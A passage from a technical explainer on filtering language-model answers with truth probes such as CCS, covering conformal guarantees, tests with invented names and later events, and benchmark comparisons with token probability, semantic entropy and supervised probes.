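Suppose the right labels for nine calibration questions have scores of 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70. For α = 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q̂ is the eighth score, 0.40, and a set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.60. For α = 10%, q̂ is the ninth score, 0.70, and the threshold falls to 0.30.

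| Probability of yes | Set for α = 20% | Set for α = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | yes | yes |
| 0.65 | yes | yes, no |
| 0.55 | empty | yes, no |
| 0.20 | no | no |

The guarantee holds because the right label of a new question is equally likely to have the lowest score of the ten, the second lowest, and so on. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, and so of being in the set. This is true even if the probe is useless, but the sets then don't help identify the right label.

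A filter based on these sets accepts an answer when its set contains exactly one label and abstains otherwise. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad apply this rule to supervised probes that separate true from false statements and classify everything else as "neither".

For yes-no questions, conformal prediction gives the same kind of filter as before, with a cut-off on how far p̃ is from 0.5. In the example, the filter keeps an answer when the larger probability is at least 0.60 for α = 20%, or above 0.70 for α = 10%. Conformal prediction chooses the cut-off but doesn't improve the ranking.

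### Wrong and answered, or wrong given an answer

A set with one label is wrong only if it leaves out the right one. The conformal guarantee therefore limits the chance that a question gets an answer and the answer is wrong. This is a joint bound, and it counts errors as a share of all questions. Someone who reads only the accepted answers needs a conditional bound, which counts errors as a share of those answers:

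P(wrong given answered) = P(wrong and answered) / P(answered)

With a joint bound of 1%, up to 10 of every 1,000 questions can get a wrong answer. At 29% coverage, those 10 are among 290 accepted answers, so up to 3.4% of accepted answers can be wrong. To keep that share at 1%, the joint bound would have to be 0.29%.

A filter can meet a bound on the joint error rate, the share of all answers that are both accepted and wrong, without separating right answers from wrong ones. The CCS probe is wrong on 12.5% of the IMDB reviews. Accepting a random 8% of its answers gives a joint error rate of 0.08 × 12.5% = 1%, but 12.5% of the accepted answers are still wrong.

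Joint bounds are popular partly because they are easier to prove. Raising the cut-off never adds wrong answers, so the joint error rate never rises. The conditional error rate can rise, as it did in the ten-answer example at the start. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that this is why ordinary conformal methods can't control selective accuracy, and they recommend testing binomial bounds from the strictest cut-off down instead. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends conformal methods to error rates that can rise with the cut-off. Its bound depends on how far the chosen cut-off moves when one labelled example changes.

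The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a user might have collected, so the error rate may exceed the bound with any one set. Because the guarantee only has to hold on average, 99 labelled questions are enough for a joint bound of 1%. The 299 accepted answers in the earlier calculation instead give 95% confidence in the particular cut-off the user has chosen.

Xu and colleagues argue that a conditional guarantee is more useful, since anyone can see whether the model answered. If c of n calibration answers are right, and the filter keeps at least a share 1 − β of right answers, their bound is

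P(right given answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

where 1 − α is the chosen coverage. However, the bound uses the accuracy on the calibration set, c/n, as if it were the true accuracy. With 1,000 calibration questions and an accuracy of 87.5%, the standard error is about one percentage point, which is as large as the whole error allowance at a 99% target.

### Results on language-model probes

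Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B to predict, before the model wrote anything, which answer the model would choose after reasoning in text. They then looked for the lowest cut-off that made at least 90% of accepted predictions correct on validation data. On eight multiple-choice datasets, the probes were confident on an average of 37% of test items.

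Coverage varied widely for other kinds of behaviour. When predicting whether the model would decline to answer, the probes were confident on just over 15% of one set of questions, 44% of another and 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests. When predicting whether the model would be confident in its answer, they had coverage of about 4%.

These probes were trained on labels that recorded what the model later wrote, not what was true, so the 37% isn't evidence about latent knowledge. A probe that perfectly predicts the model's answers repeats all of the model's mistakes. When Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether an answer would be wrong, the results were close to chance.

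The 90% target isn't a guarantee, although the paper describes it as one. A cut-off that just reaches 90% on validation data can easily fall short on new data, and the procedure doesn't allow for this. When the probes predicted whether the model would follow a required output format, accuracy fell as low as 84% on one dataset.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, took more care by training probes and choosing cut-offs on one set of questions, testing them on a second, and measuring the results on a third. The filter used two cut-offs, one for whether a question has an answer and one for whether the model's answer is right. It could let through at most 15% of the answers to unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the wrong answers to answerable ones.

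On Llama-3.1-8B, the filter met both limits and kept 75% of the right answers, compared with 31% for a single cut-off on the model's confidence. But the test set contained only 16 right answers, so the filter kept 12 and the cut-off kept 5. Wagner couldn't certify a limit on wrong answers below 50% for any model, partly because each certification set contained only 18 to 22 wrong answers. Real user questions were harder, and with false-premise answers limited to 15%, the filters kept between 9% and 25% of the questions with sound premises.

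Wagner also repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data. On Llama-3.1-8B, it produced a certified filter in 68 of those splits. Across the models, at most 5.6% of the certified filters exceeded the limit on wrong answers in the final test, which is roughly the rate the statistical guarantee allows. He warns that trying several limits and reporting the one that passed would void the guarantee.

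Xu and colleagues used changes in the activations from layer to layer to adjust a model's confidence. Across six datasets, an average of 75% of the accepted answers were right, which was better than with the other scores they tested but far from 99%. Their method also has to be trained on answers labeled right or wrong.

All of these probes and scores are therefore supervised. The same calibration would work on the scores of a CCS probe, but these results don't show how many answers the cut-off would then keep.

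### Why easy questions can't certify hard ones

Every guarantee here requires the calibration questions and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the probability of any result. This holds if both sets are random samples from the same collection, but usually not if they cover different subjects.

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) showed the effect in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, using the output probabilities of LLaMA-13B. When the calibration and test questions came from the same subject, about 90% of the answer sets contained the right answer, as intended. When the calibration questions came from high school computer science and the test questions from business ethics, only about 83% did. The drop was smaller between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

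Probes can fail more badly, because the truth direction itself may change. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained supervised probes on six of seven question-answering tasks and tested them on the seventh. They wanted to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
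|---|---|---|---|
| Default cut-off | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Split conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal for new tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Split conformal prediction met the target on average, but in a fifth of the tests it let through 47% or more of the wrong answers. A version designed for new tasks was much safer, but it discarded three-quarters of the right answers. Azizian and colleagues point out that it discards many of them because the probe's direction no longer fits the task, not because the questions are ambiguous.

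Even when the calibration set mixes easy and hard questions, the error rate on the hard ones can be far above the overall rate. Suppose 90% of accepted answers are to easy questions, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are to hard ones, with an error rate of 5.5%. The overall error rate is then 1%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single cut-off fails to hold its target within each category of prompt, and proposes adjusting the cut-off to the prompt. But *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each question is impossible without strong assumptions.

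The labels available for testing latent-knowledge probes come from questions that people can answer, so a test can seriously underestimate the error rate on harder questions. If a probe is wrong on 0.1% of accepted easy answers and 10% of accepted hard ones, a test on 299 easy answers will find no errors 74% of the time. The user would then conclude that the error rate is below 1%, even though it is 10% on the hard questions.

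If experts can answer the hard questions at some expense, the solution is to pay them to label every answer in a random sample of those the filter accepts. Leaving out answers they can't settle would bias the sample towards easier questions. Counting those answers as wrong keeps the bound on the error rate valid, but if the target is 1%, a handful of them among several hundred is enough to make the filter fail.

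## Testing the filter where the probe is confident without good reason

A filter can remove only the errors that have low scores. An answer scores low when the probe's output is nearly balanced between yes and no, but a probe that has clearly detected the wrong feature can score as high as one that is right. The filter also misses answers to questions the model can't answer if the probe gives a confident yes or no. A test with only ordinary, answerable questions won't reveal either problem.

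### Hesitant errors and systematic errors

Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of correct answers kept shows what a filter needs:

selective accuracy = accuracy before filtering × (share of right answers accepted / share of all answers accepted)

Filtering improves accuracy only if the filter accepts right answers at a higher rate than answers overall. This is possible when the probe has low confidence in its wrong answers, but may not be when its errors are systematic, meaning that the probe consistently depends on something other than truth.

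As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each of 1,000 prompts states somebody's opinion about the answer. The opinion is right half the time, and the probe always repeats it. The gap between the probe's two outputs depends on how plainly the prompt words the opinion, which has nothing to do with whether the opinion is right. The expected results are:

| Cut-off on the gap | Accepted | Right among them | Selective accuracy |
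|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The strictest filter discards 96% of the answers and gains nothing.

A real distractor would probably affect only some of the questions, and then a strict filter can do harm. In a second invented example, 800 questions contain no opinion, and the probe gets 720 of them right, with mostly hesitant errors. The other 200 contain an opinion, which the probe repeats with a wide gap:

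| Filter | Accepted without an opinion (right) | Accepted with an opinion (right) | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 (720) | 200 (100) | 82.0% |
| Loose | 600 (580) | 200 (100) | 85.0% |
| Medium | 300 (298) | 200 (100) | 79.6% |
| Strict | 100 (100) | 180 (90) | 67.9% |

The loose filter works because it removes wrong answers that the probe gave with low confidence. Tightening the filter further mostly discards correct answers, and the share of accepted answers that come from questions with an opinion rises from a fifth to nearly two-thirds.

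CCS training can make the problem worse, because its loss rewards confidence on every question, including those the model has no information about. For a statement about a city that doesn't exist, a sensible probe might give low outputs to both "Yes" and "No", such as 0.1 and 0.1. The CCS loss for that pair is 0.65, compared with 0.0025 for outputs of 0.95 and 0.05. The probe can reach the lower loss only if some feature of the activations separates the two halves of the pair, but that feature may be something other than truth.

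### Political claims among maths problems

Canavan and colleagues tested whether confidence scores separate questions a model can answer from questions with no factual answer. Using Llama 3.1 70B, they mixed correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems with political claims typical of liberals or conservatives. One claim was that the law should recognise the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. GPT-4o mini wrote a question for each political claim and rewrote the claims to remove anything a fact-checker could mark right or wrong. Every prompt consisted of a question, a claim and the words "I think this claim is".

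A good method should give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low ones, and political claims something in between. The researchers measured the ranking of the maths solutions by its AUROC. For confidence, they compared the spread of the maths scores, G, with that of the political scores, P:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Here μ_G and μ_P are the two mean scores, and the denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of both kinds. Suppose that the maths scores are 1 and −1 equally often, so their variance is 1 and their mean is 0. The measure then behaves like this:

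| Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| 1 and −1 equally often | 50% |
| 2 and −2 equally often | 20% |
| All 3 | 18% |

Some methods ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. But every unsupervised method and every method that learned from easier labelled examples had a relative confidence below 60%. If both kinds of question have the same mean score, a relative confidence of 60% means the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores. A cut-off that keeps many maths answers would then usually keep many political ones too.

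Canavan and colleagues plotted the scores of four methods to show what went right or wrong:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Good on both measures |
| CCS | Separated maths from politics |
| Ensemble of principal components, weighted by easy labelled examples | Ranked the maths solutions less well |
| Prompting with labels the model had repeatedly revised | Ranked the maths solutions well but was overconfident on politics |

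The supervised probe learned from data that an ordinary user wouldn't have, both from labelled maths solutions and from political claims with a target output of 0.5. Its success suggests that the activations contained enough information to do the task, and that the other methods failed to find it.

In an online post about the results, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues wrote that the methods were often at least as confident on the political claims as on the maths. They suggested that this was because some of the purely unsupervised methods learned to tell maths from politics, while others treated political claims like ordinary factual ones. The prompting method marked every liberal answer as correct.

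The failure of CCS fits the earlier theorem about yes-no properties. Whether a question is about maths is such a property, so the mixture in effect contained a distractor.

The researchers acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic and that the large difference between the two sources caused some methods to sort examples by source. A set of questions from a single subject wouldn't have that problem, but many real collections cover several subjects.

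Relative confidence is also an imperfect guide to what a filter would do. If the maths scores clustered around 3 and the political scores around 0, the measure would be low, yet a filter on distance from zero would correctly discard the political claims. Political claims also differ from factual questions beyond the model's knowledge. A model may well have learned which political claims are popular among the people whose writing it imitates, so a probe that scores those claims confidently could be detecting popularity rather than truth.

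### Statements about invented places, drugs and words

A cleaner test of missing knowledge uses things that nobody could have written about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made three datasets of statements that are true, false or "neither". The model should have no support for a "neither" statement or for its negation. They tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

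| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Drugs | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Words | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

A program invented the names by counting which short groups of letters follow one another in real names and then generating new names with the same patterns. The researchers removed any that turned out to exist. Of 500 invented city names, 310 passed a check against a geographical database, and 219 of those also passed a Google search.

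They then tried three supervised probes that can answer only "true" or "false". The simplest, the mean-difference probe, takes the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, adjusted for how the activations vary within each group. A conformal step then uses true and false calibration statements to set a cut-off on distance from the boundary, as in the earlier yes-no example. For an accurate probe, about 90% of the calibration statements lie beyond the cut-off on their correct side. Statements closer to the boundary count as "neither".

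At the layer where the probe did best in Llama-3-8B, it separated true statements from false ones well, but it also labelled most statements about invented cities true or false. If filtering by confidence worked, those statements would have scored in the middle, between true and false.

The method doesn't force statements with invented names to lie near the boundary between true and false. The probe learned only a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and a third kind of statement can lie anywhere along it. The conformal step doesn't help much, because it treats only positions near the boundary as unusual. It counts a statement far beyond every true statement in the calibration set as an exceptionally good example of "true". The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this case, since the calibration set contained no invented names.

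The scores for all 16 models are consistent with this. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every label is right and 0 when the labels are no better than random. The mean-difference probe averaged 0.68 on cities. A probe that labelled every real statement correctly and split the invented ones evenly between "true" and "false" would score about 0.66. Other patterns of error could produce the same score, but a probe can score about this well without recognising what the model can't know.

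The mean-difference probe was also confident about text that made no claim. It often labelled a sentence before the word that completes its claim. In one example, a question followed the statement, and the probe's label changed from false at the full stop to true at the question mark. Unfinished sentences are therefore a useful extra test that needs no expert labels, since they have no truth value and any confident output on one is a mistake.

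### A probe with three answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's remedy is to teach the probe the third answer. Their method, Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning (sAwMIL), uses the activations of every token in a statement, because the last token may not hold the information. It trains three linear classifiers, one for each answer, then combines them:

1. Treat each statement as a bag of token activations. For the "true" classifier, the true statements are positive bags, and all the others are negative.
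2. Fit a boundary that puts every token from the negative bags on the negative side. For a positive bag, constrain only the average, since most of its tokens carry no information about truth. If one token in ten should score +1 and the other nine −1, the average needs to reach only −0.8.
3. Use this boundary to relabel the tokens in the positive bags. A token stays positive only if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
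4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the relabelled tokens.
5. Repeat for "false" and "neither". Rescale the three classifiers' scores to z₁, z₂ and z₃, and turn them into probabilities with pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).
6. Apply conformal prediction to the probabilities, and abstain unless exactly one label remains. The score for a label y is [1 − (p_y − highest other probability)]/2. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the scores are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80, and a lower score means stronger support.

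The method needs examples labelled true, false and "neither" at every stage. It is a supervised probe, so its results don't show that CCS could learn the same distinction.

The table gives average MCCs, using the best layer for each model. The last three columns are for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other two:

| Method | Cities | Drugs | Words | Cities to others | Drugs to others | Words to others |
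|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 | – | – | – |
| Mean difference with conformal prediction | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Three-way classifier on the last token | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding the third answer. A plain three-way classifier on the last token did about as well as sAwMIL on the dataset it was trained on, and only slightly worse on the others. sAwMIL is clearly better when nobody knows where the claim ends. When the highest-scoring token in the whole sentence decided the label, the plain classifier fell from 0.97 to about 0.49 on the cities dataset, while sAwMIL hardly changed.

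When sAwMIL was allowed to abstain and was scored only on the answers it gave, its averages rose to 0.99 on cities, 0.87 on drugs and 0.89 on words. So filtering removed errors here, once the probe had a separate category for statements it had no information about.

CCS assumes that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line. If they were, the "true" and "false" directions would have a cosine similarity of −1. The directions that sAwMIL found were much less opposed, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take as evidence that models encode truth and falsehood separately.

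They tested the directions by adding them to the activations and measuring how much more the probability of the correct next word changed than that of a random word. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL and 0.16 for the mean difference. Another two-way probe reached 0.41 even though it often labelled invented statements true or false, so a direction's influence on what a model writes doesn't show that it is a good guide to what the model doesn't know.

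The "neither" classifier may have learned to recognise odd-looking names instead of missing knowledge, because every "neither" statement contains invented names. Good transfer from cities to drugs doesn't settle this, since the "neither" statements about drugs contain invented names too. An obscure real town that never appeared in the training data would be a harder case. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented names need further validation and suggest using facts from after a model's training period.

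### A third answer without labels

The idea of testing on later facts had already appeared in 2023 in *Does It Know?*, alongside an unsupervised probe that can also answer "uncertain". The paper calls the probe Uncertainty-detecting CCS and its dataset Temporally Measured Events (TYMES). Discarding the answers this probe marked as uncertain improved accuracy, so those answers were wrong more often than the ones kept. The improvement doesn't show that "uncertain" means the model lacks the information. Because the probe is trained without labels, the third group could also consist of badly worded questions, or of questions on an unusual subject, much as CCS divided maths from politics. If those questions were harder, discarding them would also raise accuracy.

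TYMES allows a more direct check because its true and altered news facts are dated. A probe that detects missing knowledge should mark far more facts as uncertain among those dated after the model's training data ends than among those dated before. The two groups have similar wording and subject matter, so comparing them is fairer than comparing maths with politics. The facts also use real names.

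Some later events are still predictable, such as a scheduled summit or a favourite winning an election, so a model can have good reason to lean towards yes. Altered facts may also be implausible enough to reject without any knowledge of the event. Comparing each true item with its altered version would help find both problems, because a model with no information should do no better than chance at telling them apart.

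The dataset also goes out of date. News from before 2023 is probably in the training data of current models, so a tester needs newer articles. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a dataset that could serve as a template. It contains dated news events covering seven years, each summarised in a headline of at most 30 words. More than 3,700 of the events concern the United States and only about 330 the United Kingdom, so a tester outside the United States would want a different mix. The headlines report real events, so someone would have to write the altered versions.

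### A test set with separate acceptance rates

Before relying on a filter, a user can combine these ideas into one test. The groups should share the same format, and the user should fix the probe, its orientation and the cut-off before looking at the results:

| Group | Contents | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Questions with trustworthy answers | Acceptance rate and selective accuracy |
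| Invented names | The same questions with made-up names | Acceptance rate |
| Later events | True and altered facts from after the training data ends | Acceptance rate and selective accuracy |
| Value judgements | Claims that no fact could settle | Acceptance rate |
| Planted opinions | Answerable questions with a randomly chosen opinion added | Acceptance rate and selective accuracy, separately for right and wrong opinions |

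The test questions should stay out of the probe's training set. Adding hundreds of invented names to the training data could make "contains an invented name" the most prominent difference between questions, creating a fault the probe wouldn't otherwise have. But if many of the questions from real users will be unanswerable, the training set should include a similar share of unanswerable questions, because the probe will have to learn from such a mixture.

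A single overall acceptance rate would hide the problem. Suppose that 10% of users' questions are unanswerable in the sense that the model has no information, and the probe is right on half of those by luck. On the answerable questions, the filter accepts 30% of the answers, and 99% of those are right. The overall selective accuracy then depends on how many of the unanswerable questions get through:

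| Acceptance rate on unanswerable questions | Overall selective accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% |
| 3% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 94.1% |
| 60% | 90.1% |

If the filter accepts answerable and unanswerable questions at the same rate, the error rate is almost six times the 1% that would be measured on answerable questions alone. To keep overall accuracy at 98%, the filter could accept at most about 5.6% of the unanswerable questions.

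A few hundred questions in each group are enough to detect a serious fault. With 300 questions, an acceptance rate of 30% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. Showing that the acceptance rate is below 1% would take at least 299 unanswerable questions, the same minimum as earlier.

The user can also check whether any cut-off would work by calculating the AUROC of the scores, with answerable questions as the positive cases. This requires knowing which questions are answerable, but not their correct answers. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the scores carry little information about whether the model can answer a question, and raising the cut-off will usually discard answerable and unanswerable questions at similar rates.

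Interpreting the results for planted opinions requires both the acceptance rate and the accuracy. If a filter that normally accepts 30% of answers accepts 40% when the opinion is right and 8% when it is wrong, and accuracy stays high in both cases, the opinion has weakened the probe's signal but the filter is rejecting most of the answers the opinion would have made wrong. If the filter accepts 40% in both cases, and accuracy falls from 98% with right opinions to 10% with wrong ones, the probe's answers are following the opinion and its confidence doesn't drop when the opinion is wrong. Raising the cut-off might help with the first pattern, but with the second the user needs a different probe or prompts with the opinions removed.

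## Comparing the probe with other signals of confidence

An unsupervised probe is usually not the best signal for deciding which answers to discard. In a 2026 benchmark of 16 detectors, CCS separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, which need no labels and almost no extra computation. Probes trained with labels did better than either. CCS is still useful when the model's outputs are suspect and nobody has trustworthy labels, because each of the other signals depends on either the outputs or labels.

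### What each signal needs

The cheapest signal is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. If the model answers question q with tokens t₁ to tₘ, the score is

s(q) = (1/m) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a score s of −0.16. Some researchers instead report perplexity, exp(−s), which gives the same confidence ranking, but with lower values meaning higher confidence.

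A second kind of signal comes from asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Semantic entropy, for example, groups answers that mean the same thing. If group c contains a share p_c of the answers, the entropy is

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Ten answers that all agree have an entropy of 0, an eight-to-two split has 0.50, and ten different answers have 2.30.

A user can also ask the model how confident it is. The user can request a number between 0 and 1, or use a method called P(True), which shows the model its own answer and measures how much probability it gives to "True" rather than "False".

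Probes can also score a model's written answers. If the model answers yes, the CCS probe's averaged probability p̃ is the probe's confidence in that answer. Accepting the answer only when p̃ is at least 0.9 requires the probe to agree with the model and to have a gap of at least 0.8, so this filter combines gap and agreement, as Byun and Baker's does.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, timed these signals on up to 100 examples at a time, using a 3-billion-parameter model and one GPU:

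| Signal | Labels | Access | Time | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | Output probabilities | 5 s | Misconceptions and planted falsehoods that the model finds likely |
| Stated confidence | None | Text | 11 s | Errors that the model still endorses when asked |
| Judging its own answer | None | Text or output probabilities | 174 s | The same |
| Repeated answers | None | Text, sometimes probabilities | 435–444 s | Errors that the model repeats every time |
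| Supervised probe | Dozens to thousands | Activations | 5 s | Errors in the labels, and errors on unfamiliar kinds of question |
| CCS | A few, for orientation | Activations | 19 s | Errors caused by a salient non-truth feature |

Answering repeatedly is slow because the model has to write five more answers. Judging an answer is slow partly because the model wrote about 68 extra tokens per example. Reading the probability of "True" directly would be faster.

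### CCS in a benchmark of 16 detectors

OpenHalDet covers 17 datasets, including trivia, reading comprehension, maths, summaries and computer code. The model writes a response, GPT-4o-mini labels it right or wrong by comparing it with reference answers, and each detector scores it. For the AUROC, the positive cases are the wrong responses. The first four columns average all 17 datasets, and the last averages the seven that Li and colleagues tested on the largest model:

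| Detector | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Token probability | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Judging its own answer | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| SAPLMA (supervised) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

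SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on labeled activations. CCS had the lowest average of all the detectors across the four smaller models, even though the benchmark helped it by using the training labels to decide which end of its score means "wrong".

The test labels may also have raised the scores. None of the more than 1,000 published scores for individual datasets is below 0.5, although some detectors were so weak that chance alone should have put some of their scores there. Li and colleagues mention a common rule for orienting scores, which seems to mean reporting whichever direction does better on the test labels. This would raise every weak score slightly, so an average of 0.57 may be closer to guessing than it looks.

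CCS did better on mathematical and scientific reasoning. On theorem questions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.64 for token probability. Its best result on general questions, 0.83 on HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B, is less convincing because every detector's score there is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that the test had only 64 pairs of a right and a wrong response. Without HotpotQA, CCS's average on question-answering tasks with Qwen3 8B falls from 0.58 to 0.55.

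CCS could also do better than this. By default, the benchmark takes activations from the last layer, which Roger found could be a poor choice for CCS in GPT-J. Most of the responses are free text, whereas CCS was designed for questions with two possible answers. The filtering experiment on reviews did use such questions, and there the probe's gap was a much better score than the model's raw outputs.

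### Accuracy at the same coverage

An AUROC doesn't show how many right answers a filter would lose. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* directly compares several signals, though not CCS, by applying them to the same model and discarding the same number of answers with each. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, when the filter keeps 727 of every 1,000 answers. Some entries are calculated from the paper's error rates and the share of discarded answers that were wrong.

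| Signal | Accuracy of answers kept | Right answers discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60.2% | 164 |
| Token probability | 61.7% | 154 |
| P(True) | 73.6% | 67 |
| Supervised probe | 76.8% | 44 |
| Semantic entropy | 77.9% | 36 |

Filtering by token probability was barely better than discarding answers at random, and the pattern was similar across three models and three datasets. On average, 59% of the answers it discarded were wrong, while about 55% would have been wrong with random discarding. The figure was 75% for P(True) and 85% for semantic entropy.

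The likely explanation is that the models reasoned in writing before answering, and the score covered only the tokens of the final answer. Once the reasoning reaches an answer, the model can copy it with near certainty, whether it is right or wrong.

Token probability works much better when the model answers directly. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, measured it on 700 short factual questions and found AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.86 for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model to write "I'm not sure" where its original token probability had been low. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy to abstain where labels showed that the original answer was wrong. The two versions of each model answered roughly the same share of questions:

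| Model | Coverage | Accuracy before | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 29.3% | 61.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 40.6% | 82.9% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 55.5% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8% | 24.1% | 71.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9% | 34.0% | 81.5% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 42.1% | 82.1% | 79.2% |

Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between the two methods on any model, though they note that this doesn't prove the methods equivalent. The models gave far fewer right answers after label-free training. Llama-3.1-8B could originally answer about 555 of 1,000 questions correctly, but after training it answered only about 318 correctly. Qwen3-4B went from 340 to about 73.

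Semantic entropy's rank also varies between studies. It was the best label-free signal in the abstention study and one of the worst in OpenHalDet. The abstention study used ten extra answers per question and OpenHalDet used five, and the two studies weighted the answers differently. A poor result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method is inherently poor, and this applies to CCS as well.

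Further training can change the ranking too. In the abstention study, training the models to give more right answers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points but often made the models' own confidence signals less informative, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. Before this training, semantic entropy and the supervised probe had average error rates of 31.3% and 31.5% at one set of matched coverages. Afterwards the rates were 27.4% and 26.0%. The probe's error rate fell more, probably because the researchers refitted it to the trained model's activations. That required new correctness labels, from a training set of 5,000 or 10,000 questions per dataset.

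### Confident errors

Every signal based on the model's output has trouble catching wrong answers given with high confidence. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all questions received a wrong answer with too high a token probability to flag. That figure must come from a looser cut-off than the ones in the table, where at most about 7% of questions received a wrong answer.

Misleading text can induce such errors. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, gave three models questions along with passages rewritten to contain plausible falsehoods. They looked at questions that a model usually got right without a passage and usually got wrong with the false one. The models' token-level uncertainty stayed low or fell on these questions, when a useful uncertainty score should have risen. Many questions also had almost no right answers among 15 attempts, which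 suggests that asking repeatedly wouldn't have helped much.

Popular misconceptions are a more ordinary source of confident errors. Averaging OpenHalDet's results over all five models shows how much harder the misconceptions in TruthfulQA are to detect than ordinary errors on TriviaQA:

| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Token probability | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.67 |
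| Judging its own answer | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| SAPLMA (supervised) | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern. On TriviaQA, supervised probes on the last token were about as good as token probability. On TruthfulQA, the probes had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.79, while token probability had 0.55 to 0.60.

In principle, a probe that ignores the output should be most useful for misconceptions. The supervised results suggest that the activations contain information about which answers are wrong, but CCS found little of it. Some of the supervised probe's advantage may come from training on other questions from the same dataset, from which it could learn to recognize trick questions.

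### Why the probe and the model disagree

If a probe and the model's output make different mistakes, combining them should help. In their 2023 study of supervised probes, Liu and colleagues divided the disagreements into three types:

| Type | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Confident and wrong | Unsure |
| Heterogeneity | Better on some questions | Better on others |
| "Deception" | Confident and wrong | Confident and right |

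Liu and colleagues kept the term "deception" from earlier work and don't mean that the model intends to mislead. This type was common only on CREAK, a set of claims written by crowd workers, where the probes also made many confident mistakes of their own. Elsewhere, most disagreements were of the other two types. Liu and colleagues concluded that much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions, and less of it from being right where the model's output was confidently wrong.

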